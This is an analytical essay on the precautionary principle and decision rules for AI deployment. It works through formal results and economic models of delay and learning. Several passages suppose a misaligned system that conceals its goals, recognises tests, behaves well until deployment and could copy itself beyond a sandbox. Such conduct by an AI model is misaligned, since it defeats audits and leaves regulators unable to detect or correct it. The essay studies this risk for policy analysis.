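Governments adopted the best-known version of the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992. They agreed that, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. In 1998 a group of 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists signed the stronger Wingspread Statement. They called for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if science has not fully established how it would cause harm. They also put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

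Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, classes the Rio wording as weak and the Wingspread wording as strong. The Rio wording covers only serious or irreversible damage, requires measures to be cost-effective and leaves open who has to prove what. The Wingspread wording is not limited to serious or irreversible damage and does not mention costs. Kaivanto also describes a "super-strong" version, which bans a risky activity until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur, a higher standard of proof than criminal courts require.

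In the running example, the Rio wording rules out the argument that nobody should restrict the system until researchers have established p, but it doesn't determine which of the three options to choose. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, finds it hard to see the Rio wording as more than a truism, because no reasonable decision rule demands full certainty before recommending cost-effective measures. Expected utility, for instance, recommends restricted deployment at p = 1%, even though the system is then very probably aligned.

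Under the Wingspread wording, the developer has to show that the system is safe, which the uninformative audit cannot do. But the signatories did not specify how much proof is enough, or whether restricting a system counts as a sufficient precaution. Under the super-strong version, the developer would have to withhold the system whatever the audit found.

Some philosophers read the precautionary principle as advice about what to believe, or as a constraint on which decision rules a government may adopt. Others have tried to state it precisely enough that people can use it to choose between options.

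### Choosing the option least likely to bring catastrophe

In 1997 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggested maximin, which ignores likelihood, as a formal version of the principle.

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, examined a rule under which a decision-maker should prefer whichever of two acts is less likely to lead to a catastrophe, and rank them equally if they are equally likely to lead to one.

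This likelihood rule is appealing when p is in dispute because it can be applied without agreeing on p's value. If a loss of 1,000 counts as a catastrophe, both kinds of deployment carry a chance p of catastrophe and withholding carries none, so the rule favours withholding at every p above zero. But this result depends on which losses count as catastrophes. If only the loss of 10,000 counts, neither restricted deployment nor withholding risks a catastrophe, so the rule ranks them equally, even at p = 10%, where restricted deployment has an expected utility of −73.

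The clause about equal likelihoods causes a worse problem. If the rival's system in the competitor variant would do all the damage by itself, withholding would no longer save even 50.

| Option | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Full deployment | +100 | −10,000 |
| Withholding | 0 | −10,000 |

Full deployment now dominates withholding, because it does better in one state and equally well in the other. The likelihood rule nevertheless ranks the two options equally, because the chance of catastrophe is p either way. Peterson's own dominance condition is mild and allows this tie, since it forbids only a preference for the dominated option. But a regulator who followed the rule could withhold the system, which would lose 100 if the system was aligned and would not reduce the chance of catastrophe.

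### Stewart's first theorem

Peterson proved that the likelihood rule conflicts with a set of conditions on rational choice, including that the decision-maker can rank any two options. Defenders of precaution objected that the principle is meant for people who can't do this, because they cannot compare either the probabilities or the values at stake. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that the conflict remains without that condition.

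Stewart assumes only that the decision-maker finds at least one option acceptable in any menu. She may find two options acceptable because they are equally good or because she can't compare them. In his version of the likelihood rule, an option is unacceptable if it is more likely than the alternative to lead to catastrophe. If both are equally likely to do so, both are acceptable.

The rule conflicts with a condition called covariance. Suppose an option has two possible outcomes, and the worse one is more likely. Swapping the outcomes, so that each occurs in the states where the other used to, makes the worse one less likely and changes nothing else. Covariance therefore requires the decision-maker to accept only the swapped option.

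Two catastrophes, one worse than the other, are enough to produce a contradiction. Suppose there are two designs for a release, with safeguards that fail in different circumstances. A misaligned system may be careless or may have concealed goals, and carelessness is more likely.

| Design | Aligned (95%) | Careless (4%) | Concealed goals (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +100 | −20,000 | −10,000 |
| B | +100 | −10,000 | −20,000 |

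Both designs have a 5% chance of catastrophe, so both are acceptable under the likelihood rule. But B is A with the two catastrophes swapped, and A makes the worse one more likely, so only B is acceptable under covariance. The two principles therefore conflict over A, and no decision-maker can follow both.

The percentages are there only to make the table easier to read. The proof requires only the judgement that carelessness is more likely than concealed goals, which someone can make even if they can't compare the likelihood of most other events. Unlike Peterson's proof, it doesn't use dominance. It also doesn't assume that the decision-maker's choices from different menus are consistent with each other.

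Stewart concedes in a footnote that a defender of precaution may not want the clause about equal likelihoods. Without it, the proof fails, and the decision-maker can choose B because its likelier catastrophe is the milder one. She can also deploy in the altered competitor variant, where deploying dominates. Dropping the clause seems right, since nothing in the idea of precaution requires indifference between a bad catastrophe and a worse one.

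### Accepting a single trade-off

Peterson also considered a weaker rule, which he thought no advocate of precaution could reasonably reject. It has no clause about equal likelihoods, and it rules out an option only if that option is *sufficiently* more likely than the alternative to lead to catastrophe, the two catastrophes are equally bad, and neither is negligibly unlikely. Stewart's version is weaker still, because it allows that the decision-maker may be unable to compare the catastrophes, and it covers only options with exactly one catastrophic outcome each.

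His second theorem concerns people who follow this rule but are willing to make at least one trade-off. Suppose a regulator can release a medical AI cautiously or boldly. Either release could lead to a catastrophe, a modest benefit or a cure for a major disease. The cautious release has a 1% chance of catastrophe and will probably bring the modest benefit. The bold one has a 2% chance of catastrophe and will probably bring the cure. If 2% counts as sufficiently more than 1%, the rule forbids the bold release. If the regulator finds it acceptable anyway, she contradicts the rule. The theorem requires only one such pair of options among the choices she might face.

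The proof is very short. In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) had already argued that such a conflict is unsurprising. In his view, precaution means treating catastrophes as different in kind from ordinary losses, so that no benefit can make up for them. Peterson's condition assumed instead that some change in the chance of ordinary outcomes could offset a change in the chance of catastrophe. Boyer-Kassem also doubts that lives, money and the environment can be compared on a common scale, which such offsetting would require. Daniel Steel, who defended the principle in a 2015 book, objected that any choice of which changes exactly offset each other would be arbitrary.

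Stewart answers that the theorem requires neither exact offsetting nor a common scale. The regulator only has to find the bold release acceptable, and she might do so precisely because she cannot compare a cure with an added risk of catastrophe. This is a good answer to anyone who hopes to defend the principle by appealing to incomparable values. The theorem is no objection to someone who thinks the bold release is plainly wrong and would refuse every trade of this kind, though it shows how much she has to refuse.

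Boyer-Kassem has two further complaints. The first is that Peterson's framework requires a list of possible outcomes, but precaution may matter most when outcomes are unknown, as they were when manufacturers began using the chlorofluorocarbons that later damaged the ozone layer. Stewart replies that the list can be vague and provisional, and that the principle has no interesting application if nobody can describe the danger at all. The list in the running example is vague in this way, since the loss of 10,000 stands for many different things a misaligned system might do.

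The other complaint is that Peterson's weaker rule compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. Boyer-Kassem imagines a leaking nuclear plant and a repair team that can try one of two actions. With invented numbers, the first action kills the team in one state, which has a 10% probability, and the second kills it in five states, which have a 5% probability each. On his reading, the rule compares 10% with 5% and selects the second action, which has a 25% chance of killing the team. Stewart's formulation avoids this because it compares the total probability of a fatal outcome under each act.

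The word "sufficiently" can make preferences intransitive. Stefánsson proves that a rule that ignores small differences in catastrophic risk will violate transitivity if it also permits some trade-offs and meets a further technical condition. For example, an AI system might have twenty successive levels of access, each adding a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of catastrophe and providing a worthwhile benefit. A regulator who ignores a tenth of a point prefers each level to the one below it. But she does not ignore the two-point difference in risk between the top level and no access at all, so she prefers no access to the top level, which makes her preferences cyclic.

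### Catastrophe first, everything else second

A defender of precaution who refuses every trade-off can still have a coherent rule. Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches proposed one in 2021, using what they call lexical utilities. In a dictionary, the second letters of two words matter only if the first letters are the same. Similarly, the lexical rule considers ordinary costs and benefits only if two options are equally likely to lead to catastrophe. As Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, sets it out, the decision-maker should choose option B over option A in either of these cases:

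P(catastrophe if B) < P(catastrophe if A)

or

P(catastrophe if B) = P(catastrophe if A), and B has the higher expected utility in ordinary costs and benefits

The lexical rule satisfies all the standard axioms of expected utility except continuity. Continuity implies that no outcome is so bad that a person should refuse every gamble that might lead to it, however small the chance and however attractive the other prizes. The rule violates this condition for catastrophes, which is why Stewart's second theorem does not apply to it.

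It also handles dominance better than the likelihood rule. In the altered competitor variant, both options have the same chance of catastrophe, so the decision-maker compares their ordinary benefits and deploys. In the running example, if a loss of 1,000 counts as a catastrophe, the decision-maker withholds the system whenever p is above zero.

Bartha and DesRoches defend the rule partly because some decisions are urgent and nobody can specify the probabilities and values well enough to calculate expected utility. Steel and Bartha (2023), in *Trade-offs and the precautionary principle*, extend the rule to choices among several possible catastrophes. They think that even if the rule is not quite right in theory, it may be a good enough approximation and may produce better results than a model that requires precise probabilities. This argument fits the dispute over p fairly well, because a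 regulator who can't choose between 0.1% and 10% can still see that withholding carries less risk of misalignment than deploying.

Exact ties are rare, however, so in practice the ordinary benefits would hardly ever count. A developer's decision will almost always change the overall chance of catastrophe slightly, if only by encouraging or discouraging a rival. If deploying raised that chance by one in a billion, the lexical rule would require withholding the system even if it could cure cancer.

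Stefánsson raises a different objection, about the line between catastrophes and lesser harms. He imagines a government deciding whether to lock down the economy during an epidemic. Its health advisers agree that the number of patients who need intensive care will stay one below the number the government considers catastrophic, so it is about to keep the economy open. Then a maverick whom everyone distrusts predicts one more patient. Because there is some chance that he is right, no economic benefit can now justify staying open. Under the rule, one additional patient outweighs any amount of money, but only at the threshold for catastrophe.

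Making the threshold for catastrophe vague does not help much. Suppose three releases could kill 900, 1,000 or 1,100 people with the same probability, and the deadlier ones bring larger benefits. Suppose also that a difference of 100 deaths is too small to separate a catastrophe from a lesser harm, but a difference of 200 is enough. The regulator then prefers 1,000 to 900 and 1,100 to 1,000 for the larger benefits, but prefers 900 to 1,100 to avoid the catastrophe. Her preferences form a cycle, and if she rejects any option that loses to another, she has no permissible choice.

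Stefánsson grants that some catastrophes may have a natural threshold. Human extinction either happens or it doesn't, and near-extinction may be different in kind. The lexical rule is therefore easier to defend for AI systems that might end humanity than for ones that might cause a very bad accident. He also accepts that using the rule might work better in practice than attempting a full calculation.

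### Probabilities too small to count

Under the lexical rule, any catastrophic scenario with a probability above zero is enough to block a product, and anyone can invent such a scenario for a harmless product. Most defenders of precaution therefore disregard catastrophes whose probability falls below a de minimis threshold.

A very low threshold, such as one in a million, would filter out invented catastrophes and leave the running example unchanged, because even the lowest prior in it is 0.1%. A higher threshold can make a precautionary rule reckless. Suppose the threshold is 1% and everyone agrees that p is 0.9%. The regulator disregards the catastrophe and allows full deployment, whereas she would restrict deployment if she maximised expected utility. If p then rises to 1.1%, she switches from full deployment to withholding the system, skipping restricted deployment.

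In *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020), Lundgren and Stefánsson argued against ignoring dangers whose probability falls below a threshold. One difficulty is that whether a danger meets the threshold depends on how people describe it. If a system could cause catastrophe in ten different ways, each with a probability of 0.5%, all ten fall below a 1% threshold although the total is 5%. Adding the probabilities solves this for a single system, but the regulator then has to decide whether to add them across systems too. In Stefánsson's example of chemicals that don't interact, a precautionary principle with a threshold may permit each chemical but forbid the whole set. To avoid such conflicts, a regulator would have to evaluate together every product she will ever consider.

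An alternative is to require evidence that the catastrophe is a real possibility. Relevant evidence includes a known mechanism, several independent lines of support, agreement among experts and comparable past events. For a misaligned system that conceals its goals, the evidence of a mechanism is reasonably good, since some models can recognise tests and might behave differently in them, but the evidence from precedents is weak. Most people would probably still call this scenario a real possibility, but that still involves judging it probable enough to matter.

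The quality of the evidence complicates that judgement. Suppose a regulator takes precautions when the chance of catastrophe is above a threshold of 1%. A forecasting model puts the chance at 10%, and she has 20% confidence in the model. Multiplying the figures gives 2%, which is above the threshold. With only 5% confidence, the product is 0.5%, which is below it. Carter and Peterson think it is backwards to take less precaution when the science is less trustworthy, because weak evidence should make people more careful. Defenders of multiplication can reply that doubt calls for more care only if the outcome might be worse than the model predicts. If the 10% already refers to the worst realistic outcome, doubts about the evidence should make that outcome seem less likely.

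The reply holds only if the catastrophe cannot happen when the model is wrong. If the chance of catastrophe in that case is 5%, the formula from Ord and colleagues gives a total probability of 2% plus 80% of 5%, or 6%. Distrust of a safety argument or forecast is therefore a poor reason to treat a danger as negligible. A regulator with a range instead of a single forecast can apply the threshold to the top of the range, but then faces the same dispute over the upper bound as someone using maxmin expected utility.

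### Trade-offs first, precaution second

Stewart suggests reversing the lexical order by using the common version of Levi's two-step rule. The first step weighs costs and benefits, keeping only the E-admissible options, those that maximize expected utility on at least one credible estimate of p. The second step applies caution, choosing among those options by maxmin expected utility.

The table compares the rules in four cases, counting any loss of 1,000 or more as a catastrophe and using no de minimis threshold.

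| Case | Maximin | Likelihood rule | Lexical rule | Trade-offs first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, p from 0.1% to 10% | Withholding | Withholding | Withholding | Withholding |
| Running example, p from 0.02% to 0.05% | Withholding | Withholding | Withholding | Full deployment |
| Competitor variant, p from 0.1% to 10% | Withholding | Tie | Deploying | Deploying |
| Competitor variant, withholding also loses 10,000 | Tie | Tie | Deploying | Deploying |

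The main disagreement is in the second row, where every informed person puts p at 0.05% or less. Full deployment is then best on all their estimates, so Stewart's order selects it without considering precaution. Under the lexical rule, the remaining risk decides the choice. Stewart doesn't claim to settle which is right. He expects followers of expected utility to prefer his order and strong believers in precaution to prefer the lexical rule. He adds that some people will dislike both, because they would give up some benefits for a large gain in safety and some safety for a large gain in benefits. He knows of no precise and coherent rule that captures this view.

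Putting trade-offs first removes the need for a de minimis threshold. An invented catastrophe with a probability of one in a billion cannot stop full deployment from being the best option on every credible estimate. But as Stewart acknowledges, the first step excludes very little when the range of estimates is wide.

### Listening to every expert

Stewart's order starts from a set of probabilities, and someone has to decide whose estimates go into it. After concluding that precaution fails as a rule for action, Peterson suggested in 2007 that it could still guide belief. His proposal includes the ecumenical principle, under which policymakers should consider all expert views, not only those of the most prominent experts. In his formulation, policymakers must believe what every expert believes, may believe what some experts believe and must not believe what no expert believes. He used plain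 belief instead of probabilities because averaging probabilities would make the evidence look more precise than it is.

Elkin (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, objects that this allows policymakers to side with the influential experts and ignore everyone else, which the ecumenical principle was supposed to prevent. He proposes keeping every expert's probability. If one medical expert gives a treatment a 30% chance of working and an equally reliable colleague gives it 90%, the average of 60% hides their disagreement and suggests that the evidence favours the treatment. Under Elkin's proposal, policymakers would adopt the set containing both 30% and 90%.

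A decision can depend on whether the set of probabilities includes the values between the experts' estimates. For example, one expert might put p at 0.1%, where full deployment is best, and another at 10%, where withholding is best. If the set contains only those two values, restricted deployment is not E-admissible, so Stewart's first step discards it. If the set includes everything from 0.1% to 10%, the first step keeps it. Maxmin then selects withholding in both cases, but a regulator who used minimax regret as the second step would choose restricted deployment with the full range and could not choose it with only the two values. It seems odd to rule out the middle option because no expert held a middle view, which is a reason to include the values in between.

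Elkin leaves the choice of action largely open but suggests two precautionary rules, maxmin and a rule he calls maximality. He describes maximality as permitting an option only if it is best on every expert's probabilities, which is much stricter than the usual test of that name. In the running example, no option is best on both experts' probabilities, so Elkin's version would permit nothing.

His proposal is fairer to minority views than Peterson's, but it gives the maverick in Stefánsson's epidemic example more influence, because one extreme estimate widens the set for everyone. The ecumenical principle therefore needs a test of who counts as an expert, and both sides of the dispute over AI would have an interest in how strict that test is.

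### When withholding is dangerous too

Cass Sunstein argues in *Precautions & nature* that the strongest forms of the precautionary principle are incoherent. Precautions can themselves cause harm, so a rule against every step that creates a risk of harm may forbid them too. Keeping an AI system off the market, for example, might delay a vaccine or hand customers to a less careful company. If releasing the system and withholding it could each lead to a catastrophe, a strong precautionary rule would forbid both.

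Steel replies that precautions must be proportional to the threat, which he breaks down into two conditions. Consistency means not using a version of the principle to justify a measure that the same version forbids. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the measures that meet this condition. For Steel, a version of the principle specifies how bad the harm and how strong the evidence must be, and what the remedy is. People can adjust each part to the case.

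Suppose the rule is to avoid any option for which a credible estimate of the chance of catastrophe reaches 1%. Deployment fails because some experts put p at 10%. If no credible estimate of the danger from withholding exceeds 0.1%, withholding passes, and the regulator can consistently recommend it. She might then choose a less drastic option on grounds of efficiency. If tighter restrictions could keep the possible loss below the level of a catastrophe, restricted deployment would also pass, and it would give up only 70 of the benefit instead of 100.

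Suppose some experts put the danger from withholding at 5%. A 1% threshold then rules out both options. If the regulator raises the threshold to 6%, it rules out only deployment. That restores consistency, but she has only compared the highest credible estimate for each option, 10% for deploying and 5% for withholding, which she could have done without the principle. In the competitor variant, changing the threshold doesn't help, because the chance of catastrophe is p whether or not the developer deploys. Any version of the principle strict enough to forbid deploying also forbids withholding. Steel's conditions prevent the contradiction here by leaving the regulator without a recommendation, and she would have to look for another measure, such as one that also restrained the rival.

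If the line around catastrophe is sharp and the probabilities are known, the lexical rule never forbids every option, since some option always has the lowest chance of catastrophe. But the rule loses its main practical advantage when withholding is dangerous. If withholding carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, the rule would favour deploying if p were below 1% and withholding if p were above it. The regulator would need to know whether p was above or below 1%, and the disputed range includes values on both sides.

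A precaution may also be wrong for reasons that have little to do with its practical drawbacks, such as discrimination. Health authorities have barred men who have sex with men from giving blood because HIV is more common in that group. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023) ask whether the precautionary principle justifies discrimination in such cases, and they generalise the lexical model to allow for ethical catastrophes as well as physical ones. Their model includes ordinary expected utility as a special case. Someone who regarded broad surveillance of AI users as an ethical catastrophe could use the model to give that concern the same priority as safety, but would then need a further rule for choosing between the two.

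### Precaution and foundation models

Kaivanto applies the weak, Rio-style principle to AI. Industry groups have promoted an opposing "innovation principle", under which governments should consider how regulation affects innovation. Kaivanto argues that the moderate forms of the two principles are compatible because both amount to weighing the harm of blocking a good technology against the harm of allowing a bad one. The stronger forms conflict because they treat safety or innovation as a value that nobody may trade away.

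He uses signal detection theory, which sets the level of evidence at which a decision-maker should act. With aligned and misaligned systems as the two possibilities, and full deployment and withholding as the only options, the critical level is:

critical likelihood ratio = (1 − p)/p × (cost of blocking an aligned system / cost of releasing a misaligned one)

In the running example, the costs are 100 and 10,000. The regulator should block the system if the audit result's likelihood ratio is above the critical level. This ratio is 0.99 for a pass and 2 for a fail.

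| p | Critical ratio | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.99 | Deploy | Deploy |
| 0.7% | 1.42 | Deploy | Withhold |
| 10% | 0.09 | Withhold | Withhold |

For someone who puts p at 10%, no result of this audit could justify a release, so waiting for it is pointless. Kaivanto identifies this extreme with the precautionary principle. He identifies the opposite extreme, where no result could justify a ban, with the innovation principle. Between these extremes, the best policy is to wait and monitor. For this audit, that range is only from about 0.5% to 1%. If the audit were uninformative, the range would disappear and everyone would act on their prior estimate of the costs. Kaivanto makes the same point about a public that has stopped trusting science, and expects it to split into camps that follow their own estimates.

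This account clearly explains how precaution can be rational without special rules, but it is still expected utility reasoning and needs a value for p. It also makes the dispute over AI look harder to resolve, because a middle ground would depend on better tests.

Kaivanto sees regulatory sandboxes as one way to create that middle ground. In a sandbox, a company tests a product under supervision, usually for about six months and on a small scale, so that a mistake does less harm while the regulator learns. He concludes that sandboxes can work for particular applications of foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which companies build many products, but not for the models themselves. A scheduling tool for one hospital has a limited set of users and ways to fail. A short trial of the underlying model would cover few of its eventual uses, and if the model could copy itself to other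 computers, the trial's small scale would not limit the loss.

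## Irreversible loss, waiting to learn, and repeated deployments

A supervised trial postpones full release so that a regulator can learn something first. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, analysed when this kind of delay is worthwhile. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to build on a natural area. Building destroys the area for good, while preserving it leaves both options open. If people may later learn more about what each use is worth, preserving the area has extra value, even for someone who isn't averse to risk. Arrow and Fisher called this extra value the quasi-option value.

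For an AI system, suppose that full deployment and withholding are the only options and that everyone puts p, the probability of misalignment, at 0.5%. Deploying now has an expected utility of 49.5. If the developer waits, the benefit of deploying an aligned system falls from 100 to 95, but with probability q researchers produce a decisive test in the meantime. With the test, she deploys the system only if it is aligned, which is worth 0.995 × 95, or about 94.5, on average. Without it, she deploys anyway and bears the expected loss of 50, which leaves 44.5. Overall:

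value of waiting = 44.5 + 50q

Waiting is therefore better than deploying now if q is above about 10%. The quasi-option value is 50q, the expected loss that the test would prevent. If q is zero, nobody learns anything and waiting loses about 5.

The argument also depends on deployment being irreversible. If the developer could recall the system before it did any harm, she could use the test just as well after deploying. Deploying now would then be worth 49.5 + 50q, which is more than waiting is worth, whatever the value of q.

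### How good the prospect of a test must be

The chance of a decisive test that justifies waiting depends on p.

| p | Deploying now | Waiting is better if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 89.9 | 50% |
| 0.5% | 49.5 | 10% |
| 0.9% | 9.1 | 5.5% |
| 10% | −910 | 0 |

Someone who puts p at 10% would withhold the system anyway, so she loses nothing by waiting for a test. Someone who puts p at 0.1% would wait only if a test were fairly likely, because she expects little loss for it to prevent. If q, the chance of a decisive test, were above 50%, everyone in the disputed range would agree to wait despite disagreeing about p. But q is a forecast about research, and nobody has a base rate for that either.

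A weaker test can also justify a delay. At p = 0.5%, a 10% chance of a decisive test is worth the same as a test that is certain to arrive, never fails an aligned system and catches one misaligned system in ten. The uninformative audit is worth far less, because it fails only about 1% of systems and even a fail barely changes the decision. Waiting for that audit would prevent an expected loss of about 0.05, but the delay would cause a loss of about 5.

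Uninformative audits therefore weaken this argument for delay. The argument regains its force if researchers have a realistic prospect of a better method, such as reading a model's goals from its internals, and will use the time to work on it. A regulator who wants a delay on these grounds should be able to name the research and the result that would end the delay.

### When withholding is hard to undo

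The calculation assumes that a developer who waits can still deploy later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) doubts this for a general pause on AI, because a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban, perhaps without anyone formally deciding on one. He also warns that development might move to less scrupulous companies or into military programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, progress afterwards could be sudden and more dangerous than steady progress.

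If a delay has a 10% chance of becoming permanent, the value of waiting falls to 90% of 44.5 + 50q, and waiting is better only when q is above about 21%, instead of 10%. A single developer that postpones one release faces less risk of a permanent delay than a government that halts a whole industry, although a small company might run out of money.

Choices made during development can also be hard to reverse. The economist Joshua Gans cites research on nuclear power, where military criteria shaped the early choice of reactor designs and the industry stayed with those designs instead of ones that might have been safer. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he argues for funding several approaches to AI so that regulators have an alternative if the leading one proves harmful. In quasi-option terms, the option to stop the leading approach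 is worth more if there is something to switch to.

### Learning as time passes

In the example, someone either gets a decisive test or learns nothing. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study an economy where people learn gradually. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster. If the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. Schools, for instance, might be unable to remove language models even after seeing that they harm learning. The damage is proportional to the technology's productivity, because a more capable tool does more harm when people misuse it.

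A planner who maximises expected utility should let a sector switch once its immediate gain in output exceeds this expected loss:

probability of a disaster × rate of arrival × chance of being unable to switch back × discounted loss if stuck

Every year without a disaster lowers the first factor. In their numerical example, the planner begins with a 20% probability that a disaster will come, after 20 years on average if it does. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without one lower the probability to about 8%, and 40 years lower it to about 3%. Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up later. If half the sectors could not switch back and damage ranged from one to five times a sector's output, full adoption would take about 40 years when the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years when it grows 1.8 points faster.

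When the possible damages are large, a technology that brings faster growth should be adopted more slowly. Faster growth makes an irreversible disaster worse, since the damage grows with productivity. It also puts more of the technology's total value in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of it. But if the technology would still be worth using after a disaster, at least eventually, faster growth speeds up adoption.

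Private companies adopt too quickly in the model because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, so they might adopt early when they should adopt late. A uniform tax across sectors would slow adoption without correcting the order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulator can improve on the market by barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date and leaving the others free to choose.

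The starting probability of 20% is weakly supported. Acemoglu and Lensman took a survey's median estimate of existential risk from AI, about 10%, and doubled it to cover less extreme misuse. A more serious problem when applying the model to misalignment is that it counts years without harm as evidence of safety. This is reasonable for harms that appear at a steady rate, but a misaligned system would also cause no harm while it waited for an opportunity. If it could wait indefinitely, the harmless years would have a likelihood ratio of 1, like a pass in the uninformative audit, and the planner would never learn enough to justify the delay.

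### Learning by deploying

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same rate however many sectors adopt the technology. Gans calls this lab learning and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harms are discovered only through use. His model has two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of potential users who have it. The planner then decides whether to continue.

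The running example's payoffs can go into this model if they apply in both periods, the periods count equally, and gains and losses are proportional to the share of customers served. The best share to serve in the first period is then:

| p | Without learning | With learning, deployment reversible | With learning, deployment irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| 1% | 0 | 100% | About 50% |
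| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At p = 1%, deployment has an expected utility of −1 per period, so a developer who could learn nothing would withhold the system. If she can learn and withdraw it, she should deploy to everyone, accepting an expected loss of 1 in the first period for a 99% chance of gaining 100 in the second. If she can learn but cannot withdraw it, she should deploy to about half her customers, because a larger release would commit too many of them before the evidence arrived. At p = 0.8%, irreversibility leads a developer who would otherwise have deployed to everyone to withhold the system from 38% of her customers.

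With lab learning, the first-period decision does not affect what anyone discovers, so learning gives no reason to change the pace of adoption when adoption is reversible. When adoption is irreversible, learning can give an optimistic planner a reason to wait. Two economists who agree about the payoffs and about p can therefore still disagree about a pause because they have different views of how regulators learn. Gans thinks lab learning works for products such as drugs, which behave in use much as they do in trials, but works less well where harm depends on how people respond, as with a social media algorithm that seems harmless at first.

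He is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. Neither kind of learning works well for a misaligned system that conceals its goals. Such a system may recognise a laboratory test, and if it also behaves well in the first period to reach the second, deployment produces no signal. In the irreversible case, the developer then has no reason to deploy at p = 1%, because it would be taking the risk without learning anything.

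*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a sandbox trial, then use any trial results to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it. This requires the trial to be informative. In the paper's model, a tax equal to the expected damage doesn't produce the best outcome, because developers have different beliefs about the risk and the regulator cannot observe those beliefs. This fits the dispute over p, since a tax would deter the developers who worry most about misalignment and have less effect on those who dismiss it.

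### Growth against extinction

Nobody can learn from a mistake that causes extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) does not model learning and asks how long a society should run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a constant annual risk of ending humanity. The society should continue until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by that risk. Jones puts this value at about 6 in the United States today, and it rises as people get richer because extra consumption matters less to them.

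A parameter called γ determines how quickly well-being rises with consumption. With γ = 1, doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount of well-being. With γ = 2 or more, well-being has an upper limit.

| γ | Years of use at 1% annual risk | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction | Years of use at 2% annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | 0 |
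| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | 0 |

At an annual risk of 1%, the growth rate divided by the risk is 10, so the society runs the AI until the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10. At 2%, the ratio is 5, which is already below the value of a year of life, so the society should not run the AI at all. With γ = 1, doubling the risk changes the answer from forty years to none. Experts disagree about p by a factor of a hundred, so they can't use the model to settle a deployment decision. Jones says that he made up both risk figures to illustrate the tradeoff.

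Jones finds one important exception to the caution at higher values of γ. If AI also reduced deaths from other causes, a large risk of extinction could be acceptable, because lives would then be weighed against lives. In a post also called *The AI Dilemma*, Tom Houlden extended the model to cover pauses that allow progress on safety. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code. After the correction, pausing was best in some cases that his original table had missed.

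Bostrom builds his argument on that exception. He considers only people alive today and sets aside the interests of future generations. Without superintelligence, he assumes, they have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine might hold their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises their life expectancy when

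(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life instead, the limit would be one-third.

Even when the limit on acceptable risk is high, waiting may be better than launching immediately, since the risk may fall with time. With 40 years left on average, people have roughly a 2.5% chance of dying in any year they wait. If the years lived while waiting are a small part of the total, another year is worthwhile only if safety research raises the chance of a successful launch by more than 2.5% of its current value. At a risk of 20%, that means cutting the risk by more than 2 percentage points in the year. At a risk of 1%, even eliminating the risk would not justify a full year's wait.

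This explains why slow safety progress generally favours an earlier launch in Bostrom's model, just as a low q favours deploying now in the running example. But if the risk is extreme and hardly falls, the best choice is never to launch. He expects safety research to be most productive just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. In many of his cases, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years.

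Bostrom also models safety tests. The initial risk takes one of seven equally probable values between 1% and 99%, and a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so very dangerous systems fail repeatedly. The best plan is then to launch early after repeated passes and wait longer after repeated failures, instead of fixing a date in advance. But the model assumes that dangerous systems fail more often, which is not true of an uninformative audit. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge will act on the results.

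The result depends heavily on whose interests count. Someone who also gives weight to future generations would accept a much lower risk. Bostrom leaves that perspective for later work and says that his analysis does not by itself imply particular policies. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for acceleration, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's assumptions are also far more generous than those of the running example. Few releases of a single AI product could plausibly offer users another 1,360 years of life, and a developer relying on Bostrom's reasoning would have to show that its own system brought such life-extending medicine closer.

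### Information that makes a probability less precise

All these models use a single prior. A person who maximises expected utility with one prior never loses by receiving free information, because she can ignore it. But with a set of priors, information can make the decision worse. The cause is dilation, which the statisticians Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied in 1993. A range of probabilities dilates when it widens no matter what the new information turns out to be.

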